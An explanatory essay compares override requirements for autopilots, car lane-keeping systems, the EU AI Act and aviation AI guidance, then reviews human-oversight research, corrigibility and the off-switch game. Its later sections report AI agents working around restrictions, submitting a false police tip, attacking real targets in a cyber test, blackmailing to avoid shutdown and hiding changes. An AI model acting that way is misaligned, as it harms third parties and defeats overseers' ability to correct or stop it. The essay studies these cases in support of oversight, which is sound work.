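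The landing showed that Autoland can land an aircraft safely in bad conditions, but it did not test the cancel control, because nobody used it. It also exposed a problem that a cancel control does not solve. A crew who want Autoland to keep flying should be able to correct the information it sends to controllers without turning it off.

### Legal authority and the ability to prevail

The King Air's operator cited § 91.3 of the FAA's regulations to justify the pilots' choice to leave a system on. That section makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority on its operation, and lets a pilot break the operating rules as far as an emergency requires. International rules also give the pilot in command final authority. This authority includes the right to leave a system on.

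Section 91.3 establishes who is in charge of an aircraft, but it does not require manufacturers to build controls that a pilot can always overpower. The captain of Qantas 72 kept his legal authority when his sidestick stopped working for 1.8 seconds, but he physically could not exercise it. The F-16 student had a working override but could not use it.

Billings's argument from responsibility is strongest when pilots are held responsible for something they cannot control, because that seems unfair. One remedy is to give pilots that control. Another is to hold the manufacturer responsible for the limit on the pilot's control, and the system safety rules partly do this by requiring an analysis of how the limit might fail. The Australian investigators took much the same view of Flight 72, tracing the accident to the equipment and its design and praising the crew. Holding the manufacturer responsible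 does not help a pilot who has seconds to act, but an override does not help either if it takes longer to use than the fault lasts.

Section 25.1329 does not settle the dispute, because its provisions on overriding cover the autopilot and automatic thrust. On an A330, these are separate from the system that enforces the hard limits. Pilots of both the A330 and the 777 can disengage the autopilot by force. If they then keep pulling, they can stall a 777 but not an A330 in normal law. The section applies to airliners and larger business jets, so neither the F-16 nor the King Air had to meet it.

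The autopilot rule requires a means of keeping the aircraft within a safe range of speeds while the flight guidance system is in use. It does not limit what a pilot can do when flying by hand. Since the rule does not require full envelope protection, the FAA and EASA can approve either the Airbus or the Boeing approach.

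## Override requirements for AI systems and automated driving

A driver who turns the steering wheel against a lane-keeping system does much the same thing as a pilot who pushes on the control column while the autopilot is engaged. United Nations vehicle regulations cover this kind of override, in one case with a force limit and a track test. The European Union's AI Act covers systems as different as exam-marking software and medical devices, and its provisions on overruling them are more general.

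The aviation rule and its guidance provide four points of comparison: a way to switch the autopilot off, safety when the pilot opposes it without switching it off, limits on the state in which it leaves the aircraft, and a warning before it hands back control. The warning comes mostly from the FAA's guidance, not the rule.

### Steering against a lane-keeping system

UN vehicle regulations apply in countries that have adopted them under a 1958 agreement, including the EU states, the UK and Japan, but not the United States. Regulation 79, on steering, covers systems that help keep a car in its lane while the driver remains in charge. The driver must be able to override the system at any time by a deliberate action, and this must take no more than 50 newtons (about 11 pounds) of force at the steering wheel.

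The 50-newton limit is less than half the 25 pounds in the FAA's autopilot guidance, although a steering wheel and a control column are not directly comparable. The limit is the most force a driver should need, whereas the FAA gives 25 pounds as an example of a push firm enough to show that a pilot means to take over.

Regulation 79 includes a test of the limit on override force. A test driver takes the car round a marked curve with the system steering, at 80–90% of the maximum sideways acceleration the manufacturer specifies. The driver then steers out of the lane against the system, and the car fails if this takes more than 50 newtons.

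The driver must also be able to switch the system off with a single action, and it must then stay off until the driver deliberately turns it on again. If the driver lets go of the wheel, a visual warning must appear within 15 seconds and a warning sound must start within 30 seconds. The system must switch itself off no more than 30 seconds after the sound starts.

A newer regulation from the vehicle forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), covers driver control assistance systems, which can combine steering and speed control. The driver still has to watch the road and remains responsible for driving.

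### Overriding automated lane keeping

Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car themselves on motorways and similar roads. The driver need not watch the road but must be ready to take over. The regulation limited these systems to 60 km/h when it came into force in January 2021, but amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h.

Its treatment of driver input is the closest match to an autopilot's force disconnect.

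| Driver's action | Result |
|---|---|
| Turns the wheel beyond a set force and duration | Overrides the steering; switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Brakes harder than the system is braking | Overrides the speed control; switches the system off if the driver is holding the wheel |
| Presses the accelerator | May override the speed control; if it does and the driver is holding the wheel, the system switches off |
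| Brakes or accelerates firmly without holding the wheel | The system keeps steering and tells the driver to take over |
| Uses the off switch | Switches the system off, with safeguards against an accidental press |

The regulation requires the steering threshold to include a force and a duration, but the manufacturer chooses the values and justifies them to the organisation that tests the car for approval. The threshold has to prevent accidental overrides, such as when a driver's knee brushes the wheel, and it has to vary with signs of whether the driver is paying attention, such as where the driver is looking. The FAA similarly lets the manufacturer choose the force that disengages an autopilot, but its guidance does not tie that force to where the pilot is looking.

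Under the regulation, the driver can use the brake pedal to increase the system's braking but not to reduce it. If the system is slowing the car at 2 m/s², a driver who presses the pedal hard enough for 3 m/s² gets 3, but one who presses only hard enough for 1 m/s² does not reduce the braking. The manufacturer may decide whether the accelerator overrides the system, but pressing it must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements. The driver can therefore always slow the car more, but not necessarily speed it up. The FAA's special conditions for hard limits on angle of attack contain a similar asymmetry between lowering the nose and raising it.

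Regulation 157 is most usefully compared with Nagoya when the driver overrides only part of the system. A driver who brakes without holding the wheel has taken over the speed but not the steering. The Nagoya pilots had similarly taken over the elevator but not the stabilizer, but their autopilots could remain partly overridden indefinitely without any alert. The car must immediately signal the driver to take over, and it eventually stops if the driver does not respond.

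The manufacturer must ensure that the driver has control of the steering when the system is switched off, for example by putting the off switch on the steering wheel or checking that the driver is holding the wheel. This prevents a car at motorway speed from being left with nobody steering. An airliner's off switch has no such condition, so switching off the car's system is slightly less direct than under § 25.1329.

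### When the car may resist

The introduction to Regulation 157 says that the driver can override the system at any time, but the detailed requirements contain exceptions. If the system detects that the driver's input is creating an imminent collision risk, it may reduce or suppress the effect of that input on any control. The regulation defines an imminent risk as one that braking at less than 5 m/s², about half the acceleration due to gravity, could not avoid.

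The system may also delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre until the risk of collision has passed. For severe failures of the car or the system, the manufacturer may use a different override strategy, which it has to justify during approval.

Section 25.1329 does not give an autopilot comparable permission to keep hold of the controls. The argument for allowing this in a car is that the driver may not have been watching the road. A driver who looks up from a message and grabs the wheel could steer into the next lane without knowing that a lorry is there. The system has been monitoring that lane, and the event may be over before the driver understands what is happening.

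The exception that lets the system resist the driver has the same weakness that Qantas Flight 72 exposed, because it depends on the sensors being correct. If the system wrongly detects a vehicle beside the car, it could suppress a swerve the driver needs to avoid a real obstacle ahead. The exception is narrower than the A330's hard limits, since it applies only while the system detects an imminent collision, but the driver has no quick way to correct a false detection.

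### Handing control back to the driver

When the system needs the driver to take over, it issues what the regulation calls a transition demand and continues driving. Within four seconds it must strengthen the warning and, if the car is moving, add a warning the driver can feel. If the driver does not take over, the system stops the car, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². It may not begin this stop until ten seconds after the demand, unless there is a severe failure.

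At 130 km/h, a car covers about 360 metres in ten seconds and needs about 160 more to stop when braking at 4 m/s². If a road the system cannot handle is known in advance, the system has to issue the demand early enough to stop before reaching it, which at this speed means at least half a kilometre before that road.

These requirements are firmer than the FAA's "bark before bite" advice, which sets no minimum time for the out-of-trim alert and lets manufacturers limit the jolt in other ways. Car designers have an advantage because a car can stop in its lane with its hazard lights flashing if the driver doesn't respond, while an aircraft in flight cannot stop. Stopping in lane may still be dangerous on a motorway.

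Regulation 157 gives less guidance on the state in which the system leaves the car. It allows corrective steering to continue briefly and fade out as the driver gets used to steering again, but it does not classify the disturbance at handover by severity, as § 25.1329 does. Cars also have no close equivalent of an aircraft's stabilizer, which can run to its limit while the pilot holds the controls.

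The original text also guarded against another hazard by not allowing the car to drop automatically into a lesser mode that continuously controlled its steering or speed. The crew of Eastern Flight 401 lost altitude hold in roughly that way while their autopilot stayed on. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*, a page on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists a later proposal for clarifications. Its items include the paragraphs on moving to assisted driving and on switching the system off by input to the driving controls.

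### Vehicles that drive themselves completely

In June 2026 UNECE's vehicle forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). One, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as number 185, is a UN regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale. The other is a global technical regulation, which countries outside the 1958 agreement, such as the United States, can also adopt.

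These texts rely much less on detailed performance figures. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed global technical regulation would require manufacturers to run a safety management system and test their vehicles virtually, on tracks and on real roads. They would then have to present a safety case, a structured argument that the system can perform the entire driving task safely. They would also have to keep monitoring the vehicles after sale.

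That approach suits a vehicle that may have no steering wheel. A force threshold is useless to a passenger with no controls to push, so the system has to deal with failures that a driver would otherwise handle. Regulation 157's timings depend on a person in the driving seat who can take over within seconds, so they cannot apply to an empty vehicle.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many systems used in recruitment, education, migration and access to essential services. The text published by the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

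- understand what the system can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse" its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

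The duty falls first on the provider, the company that develops the system or has it developed and puts it on the market. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, or identify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. Another article requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A recruiter overseeing a system that ranks job applicants must therefore be able to reject its ranking. Article 14 does not give applicants that power or require the recruiter to use it.

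"Override" also means something different here. A pilot overrides an autopilot while it is still moving the controls, whereas the recruiter overrides a ranking after the system has produced it and usually has time to think. With that kind of system, being able to disregard an output may be all the protection the recruiter needs against a wrong answer.

Article 14 leaves a gap when a system keeps acting after a person overrides it. Suppose software recalculates benefit payments every night. An official has the power to override the output and corrects one claimant's payment, but the next run reverses the correction because the software's data hasn't changed. The A300's stabilizer counteracted the first officer's push in much the same way. This design might violate Article 14's general duty of effective oversight, but the article has no equivalent of paragraph (l) of the autopilot rule, which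 deals specifically with overrides.

The phrase "safe state" in Article 14 comes closer to the third part of the aviation rule. The Nagoya autopilots stopped when the crew switched them off, but they left the stabilizer at its nose-up limit. A stop button that left a high-risk AI system's surroundings in a similarly dangerous condition would be hard to reconcile with the article. But the article does not define a safe state, and some systems may not have one. It also does not specifically require a warning before a system hands a task back to a person, although the requirement that people be able to detect anomalies may call for one in practice.

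The provision on remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, is more concrete. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, which an inspector can check. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum authorities, which include some of the most likely users of the technology, are exempt where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate.

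Nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Cooley, a law firm, reports that an amending regulation postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products covered by certain EU safety laws. Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A similar exemption lets older airliners keep their original autopilots.

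### Why aircraft fall largely outside Article 14

The AI Act lists civil aviation and motor vehicles among the products that already have their own approval systems. Only a few of its articles apply directly to these products, and Article 14 is not among them. An airline that used AI to select job applicants would have to comply with Article 14, but the maker of an AI-based autopilot would seek approval from EASA instead.

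The Act applies to aircraft indirectly, through Article 108, which amends the EU's main aviation safety law. Under the amendment, the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA began adapting those requirements to aviation on 10 November 2025 with NPA 2025-07, which is still a proposal. The EASA notice describes it as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, meant first for the areas named in Article 108 and possibly for the rest of aviation later. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

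How much authority a person keeps depends on the level of AI. EASA (2026) set out four levels in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities.

| Level | What the AI does | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No direct interaction |
| 1 | Helps a person analyse information or decide | The person decides |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes actions automatically | The person oversees it |
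| 3 | Runs operations automatically | Little or no intervention in real time |

NPA 2025-07 covers Levels 1 and 2. A separate technical guidance paper, released for comment in June 2026, adds Level 3, in which the human user may be elsewhere or absent, according to EASA's announcement. Neither document is binding by itself, but according to EASA's AI roadmap, the agency was already applying its first two papers to particular designs through special conditions.

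The conference paper calls for a "clear and workable" human oversight role that includes training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. Alerting and recovery correspond roughly to the warning and the harmless state in the aviation rule, so this list is closer to § 25.1329 than Article 14 is. The paper also advises authorities to ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The same question applies to the designers' assumption that pilots would always press the button first. But the paper's items are topics for a manufacturer to address, and it specifies no forces or times for them.

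Inside Unmanned Systems describes an example from EASA's earlier guidance in which a system detects obstacles using lidar (distance measurement with laser light). The flight crew monitor the system and can override or disconnect it at any time.

### The FAA's approach to AI in aircraft

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, issued in July 2024, contains no separate override requirement for AI. It calls for regulators to use existing aviation rules unless they prove inadequate. It also calls for them to treat questions about how people and automation work together as ordinary human factors questions, unless AI brings a risk that other automation does not.

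An AI-based autopilot on a new airliner would therefore have to meet § 25.1329 like any other autopilot, including the paragraphs on overrides. By deciding not to write new rules, the FAA gives pilots more specific protection on overrides than Article 14 gives the people overseeing other AI systems.

Showing compliance would be harder for a neural network than for a conventional autopilot. Engineers can read a conventional autopilot's program and confirm that the trim stops when a pilot pushes on the column. A neural network learns its behaviour from data, and the FAA roadmap acknowledges that engineers cannot trace the requirements through to its thousands of numerical weights. Flight tests would sample only some of the possible forces, speeds and durations. A designer could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the protection outside the network, with a simple switch or conventional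 program that cuts off the trim whatever the network commands. Older Boeings used column cutout switches to stop the trim decades ago. The roadmap lists a related idea, software that monitors and restricts an AI system's output, as a subject for research.

The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) sorts automation by task. "Assistive" automation helps a pilot perform a task. "Supervised" automation performs the task while the pilot watches, and must let the pilot take over. "Alternative" automation needs no supervision while operating, but the pilot can still do the task. "Autonomous" automation gives the pilot no means of doing the task, so it must respond properly in every possible condition.

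The categories apply to tasks, so a single aircraft can have systems in several categories. An ordinary autopilot is supervised, while a future system for avoiding other traffic might be autonomous. The framework offers common terms for later rules but does not itself require a manufacturer to choose a particular category. In effect, a designer can remove the pilot's override but must then meet a much heavier burden of proof.

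EASA's guidance uses the term "human-AI teaming", but the FAA advises against the word "teaming" because it suggests the system is a colleague. The FAA wants pilots to understand that they cannot reason or negotiate with a system, and that its designer is responsible for how it behaves.

### Which requirements an inspector could test

Regulation 79 has the clearest test because it limits the force needed to override the steering to 50 newtons. Regulation 157 sets times that an inspector can measure, but lets the manufacturer set the steering force. The autopilot rule requires specific behaviour and relies on officials to judge it. Article 14 mostly states general abilities, as do the EASA and FAA documents on AI, except where those documents rely on existing aviation rules.

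| | Switching off | Opposing it while it is on | State left behind | Warning before handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| § 25.1329 and FAA guidance | Quick control on both wheels | No potential hazard | Graded limits on the jolt | Out-of-trim alert advised, no minimum time |
| UN Regulation 79, lane keeping | Single action | At most 50 N at the wheel | No graded limit | Visual within 15 s of letting go, sound within 30 s |
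| UN Regulation 157 | Protected switch; driver must have the steering | Manufacturer sets force and duration; system may resist in an imminent collision | Steering help may fade out; no graded limit | Normally at least 10 s before an automatic stop |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Stop button or similar | Person can override or reverse an output | "Safe state" after a stop, undefined | Not specifically required |
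| EASA conference paper on AI | Not specified | Override listed as a topic | Recovery listed as a topic | Alerting listed as a topic |
| FAA roadmap for AI | Existing rules | Existing rules | Existing rules | Existing rules |

Some of Article 14's generality is unavoidable, because no single force or time could suit both a recruitment system and a medical device. Technical standards for particular kinds of system could supply the missing measurements. For the benefits software, a standard could require that an official's correction remain in place through the next 30 nightly recalculations unless someone enters new information. An inspector could test this in an afternoon by running the software on sample claims.

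## Whether people can overrule AI systems in practice

To correct a wrong benefit payment, an official has to notice it, judge the case better than the software did, and act before the mistake does harm. The software also has to let the correction stand. An override can fail at any of these points.

### How well people correct AI advice

Most experiments on this subject test people's judgement. Researchers give people a question and an AI system's answer, then count how often they reject wrong answers.

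*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions for which an AI system had low confidence in its answers. The system was right on 46 and wrong on 76. People answered either unaided or after seeing the system's top two answers. On the questions the system got wrong, people were right 19.3% of the time unaided and 24.6% with help, a gain of 5.3 percentage points that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.213). On the questions the system got right, the same help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points (p = 0.006).

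People who saw the system's wrong answers adopted them more than half the time. But participants without AI help also failed on four out of five of these questions. Participants didn't know enough to correct the system, and the power to overrule it would not have changed that. The selection favored hard questions, so people may do much better at overseeing easier work.

Experts also defer to AI suggestions, though less than their less experienced colleagues do. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

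*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but slightly worse than the better of the two alone (a standardised difference of −0.23). The combination tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the human, and to do worse when it was the AI. Human oversight therefore works best on the shrinking set of tasks that people already do well.

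People in these experiments considered a finished answer, whereas overseeing an AI agent means following a task of many steps while it is in progress. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents. They assume that an agent will follow its plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts save time but fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss a fault. The Bournemouth crew made a similar assumption when they took the falling airspeed for a normal part of the approach.

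### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green (2021) thinks such findings undermine policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* surveys 41 of these policies and finds that they rely on people to do things that the evidence suggests they cannot do. Green argues that the policies are worse than ineffective because they let an agency defend a faulty algorithm by pointing to the official who has the last word, and let the agency and its supplier blame that official when the algorithm causes harm.

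Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a system they barely control. One of her examples is the crew of Air France Flight 447.

Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that any proposed human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. The first step resembles certifying an autopilot.

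Other researchers think organisations can make oversight work if they design the job properly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out several conditions. Overseers must know they are allowed to override the system, and their training must include cases in which it is wrong. They need to see the system's confidence and limits when they decide. Overriding it must also not harm their careers, as it can where managers count how many cases each person completes.

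*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that the overseer's work needs to be designed, because overseers can trust the system too much or redo everything themselves. An official who rechecks every benefit payment by hand will catch the mistakes, but then the software saves no work.

These proposals only partly answer Green. They describe what good oversight would need, but he asks for evidence that a particular arrangement provides it. His critics have a better argument when removing the official would leave nobody able to correct an obvious mistake, since even a poor overseer catches some errors. Green's own scheme allows human oversight when evidence supports it. The harm he describes comes from using the overseer to justify accepting a system that is not safe enough without one. Aviation regulators did much the same before 1996, when they relied on crews to notice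 that an autopilot was behaving badly.

### AI agents that worked around restrictions

An autopilot does not represent a pilot's push on the controls as an attempt to overrule it, so it responds much as it would to a gust. An AI agent built on a language model can interpret an instruction to stop and reason about what to do next. This could make it easier to overrule than an autopilot, since a person can explain what they want in ordinary words. But the agent can also use that reasoning to find another way to finish the task after being told to stop.

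Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which the company's Claude models acted on real websites and systems in ways nobody had intended. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. In most cases, Claude could not complete a task within the limits it had and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects on the outside world minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

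On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police while generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. The tip was marked as spam, and about two months passed before Anthropic detected and reported it. Switching the model off during those two months would not have withdrawn the tip.

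The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saw more serious behaviour from a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5. The institute had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual cyber safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall, although the model often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. The fact that an agent can describe a limit correctly is therefore weak evidence that it will respect it.

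These cases show how models treated limits set in advance. None includes a running model refusing a person's order to stop, and a direct order might have worked better. But limits set in advance are the main control people have over an agent they are not watching.

The worst cases also seem to be rare. After four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further case as severe. No team of people could read that many transcripts, so Anthropic had to rely on the kind of system it was investigating. Anthropic found that, in the four incidents, Claude had tended to dismiss evidence that it was on the real internet and had been willing to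 cause harm in narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic had also wrongly told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access.

AI models have resisted shutdown in simulations. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed a fictional supervisor to avoid being shut down. Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests, but its researchers have also collected newer cases of models acting against users' instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a code change.

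Developers now write down how they want models to respond to correction. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should not undermine legitimate human efforts to stop, correct or retrain it. Claude may object, and may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not resist through deception or sabotage. A 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibits models from adopting self-preservation or evading shutdown as goals. Both documents describe what the developers aim for in training. The July incidents happened six months after Anthropic published its constitution, so a clear written standard did not ensure that its models met it.

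### Corrigibility

AI researchers call an agent corrigible if it accepts correction. Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky introduced the term to the field in *Corrigibility* (2015). They wanted an agent that would tolerate or assist attempts to change it or shut it down, would not deceive its programmers, and would keep its safety measures working.

Overruling an AI system can be difficult because an agent pursuing almost any goal does better if it stays on. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent for coffee, which cannot fetch it if it is switched off. No one has to program the robot with a survival instinct, because avoiding shutdown is part of getting the coffee.

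Paying the agent to shut down does not solve the problem. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 points to it, and shutting down when somebody presses a button is worth some other amount:

- At 8 points, the agent does better by disabling the button.
- At 12 points, it does better by getting somebody to press the button, or by pressing it itself.
- At exactly 10 points, it is indifferent.

Soares and his co-authors studied ways to make an agent indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed. Such an agent has no reason to stop people from pressing the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, so it would gain nothing by reporting that the button's wire had come loose.

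### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues gave an AI agent an incentive to keep its off switch working. The agent is designed to do what is best for a person but has incomplete information about what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to allow it. The action is worth U to the person, where U may be negative, and switching off is worth 0.

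If the person always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, and it is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad. The agent learns something about U from the person's decision that it would not learn from a random power cut.

Suppose the agent believes an action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. A perfect overseer would allow the action only if it were good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

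Now suppose the overseer makes the wrong decision at rate e, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

6 × (1 − e) − 4 × e = 6 − 10e

| Overseer's error rate | Value of deferring | Value of acting at once | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 | Defer |
| 10% | 5 | 2 | Defer |
| 25% | 3.5 | 2 | Defer |
| 40% | 2 | 2 | Equal |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | Act at once |

The break-even error rate of 40% equals the agent's own chance of being wrong, as it does whenever the possible gain and loss are the same size. An agent that is 95% sure of its action does better by deferring only if the overseer errs less than 5% of the time. As agents become more accurate, or merely more confident, human overseers have to meet a higher standard.

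The agent's incentive to defer also depends on the kind of error the overseer makes. If the overseer approves everything, deferring is worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as acting at once. Such an overseer protects nobody, but the agent has no reason to bypass them. If the overseer stops every bad action and 70% of the good ones, the value of deferring falls to 1.8, and the agent would do better to act without permission. In this model, excessive caution gives the agent a reason to disable the switch, whereas the human deference seen in the experiments only makes the switch much less useful.

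Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic overseer, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For an agent whose belief about U follows a normal distribution, they showed that the advantage of deferring over the next best choice is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the agent's belief. E[π′] measures how strongly the overseer's willingness to allow an action rises with the action's value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the overseer reverses the agent's best guess. The first term grows when the agent is unsure and the overseer is discerning. The second is what the agent would expect to lose if the overseer's decisions were random.

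The result does not always favour letting a person overrule the machine. In the paper's example, a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool alone, and an off switch would be irresponsible because the car's task is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. Envelope protection on an airliner rests on a similar comparison between the reliability of the computers and that of a frightened pilot.

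### Objections to the model

The game assumes that the agent aims to benefit the person. An agent trained to complete tasks may act as if only completing them mattered, and uncertainty about what the person wants would then not restrain it. Today's language models also do not use an explicit set of beliefs to calculate the value of deferring, so the theorem can guide designers but does not predict what Claude will do.

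Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that making an agent more uncertain gives it a stronger reason to defer but makes it less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from. Designers therefore cannot simply make an agent very uncertain. In the paper's model, the person is also the agent's only source of information about U. If the agent could learn about U another way, it might do better by disabling the switch, learning about U, and then deciding for itself.

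Later work relaxed some of the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) called the normal distribution and the original model of human error typically unrealistic, and solved the game for any belief and any pattern of mistakes. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) studied people with limited reasoning who have to communicate their preferences, sometimes with a penalty for doing so. They found that an agent will leave its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about what the person wants, though this uncertainty may not be enough.

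Asking also takes time. If each request loses the person 1 point in the example above, deferring is worth 5 − 10e and stops being worthwhile at an error rate of 30%. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the problem to a series of decisions where the agent either acts or asks each time. The agent asks because of rewards it has learned, rather than uncertainty built into it. This is closer to how developers train real agents, but good behaviour then depends on getting the rewards right.

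The assumption that switching off has a value of 0 fits aviation worst. It means that stopping leaves the world as it was, but switching off the autopilots at Nagoya left the aircraft badly out of trim.

### Where the comparison with autopilots holds

The effects of an AI agent's actions, like an autopilot's, can last after the system stops. A false tip stays in a police inbox, a deleted file stays deleted, and a payment stays in the wrong account. A developer can prepare for this by keeping records and making actions reversible where possible, which serves the same purpose as limiting how far an autopilot may trim against a pilot.

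Developers can also foresee that people will sometimes oppose an AI agent, just as designers could foresee that pilots would sometimes oppose an autopilot. People interrupt agents, change their minds, withdraw permissions and undo part of the work while the rest continues. A developer who tests an agent only with cooperative users makes the same mistake as the designers who assumed that pilots would always press the disconnect button first. When a person undoes an agent's work, the agent should not treat the change as a fault to repair.

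The comparison with autopilots is weaker when AI systems act quickly. A pilot pushing against the trim at Nagoya had, by the rough estimate, about 12 seconds before the elevator could no longer counter it. If a company ran, for illustration, 50 agents that each acted every five seconds, they would take 120 actions in that time. A person could stop all the agents but could not judge each action. Monitoring software can help, although people then have to rely on it.

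An agent also has no equivalent of the control column, which lets a pilot feel the autopilot's resistance while opposing it. Even that cue failed at Nagoya. Someone overseeing an agent usually sees text, which may leave out the step that matters. Stopping one process also doesn't stop any other agents it has started, jobs it has scheduled or people acting on messages it has sent.

Developers can partly avoid this problem by placing the stop outside the agent. Like flipping the trim cutout switches on older Boeings, withdrawing an agent's passwords or network access works regardless of the model's reasoning. Anthropic did this when it turned off live internet access for its evaluations. However, the agent can then no longer do legitimate work that needs the connection, and cutting it off halfway through a task can leave the task in a worse state than letting it finish.

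AI systems are also harder to test than autopilots, which respond to a test pilot's push exactly as they would to an airline pilot's. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed its scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often, but their output more often included statements that they were being tested. They may therefore attack more often in ordinary use than they did in the test.
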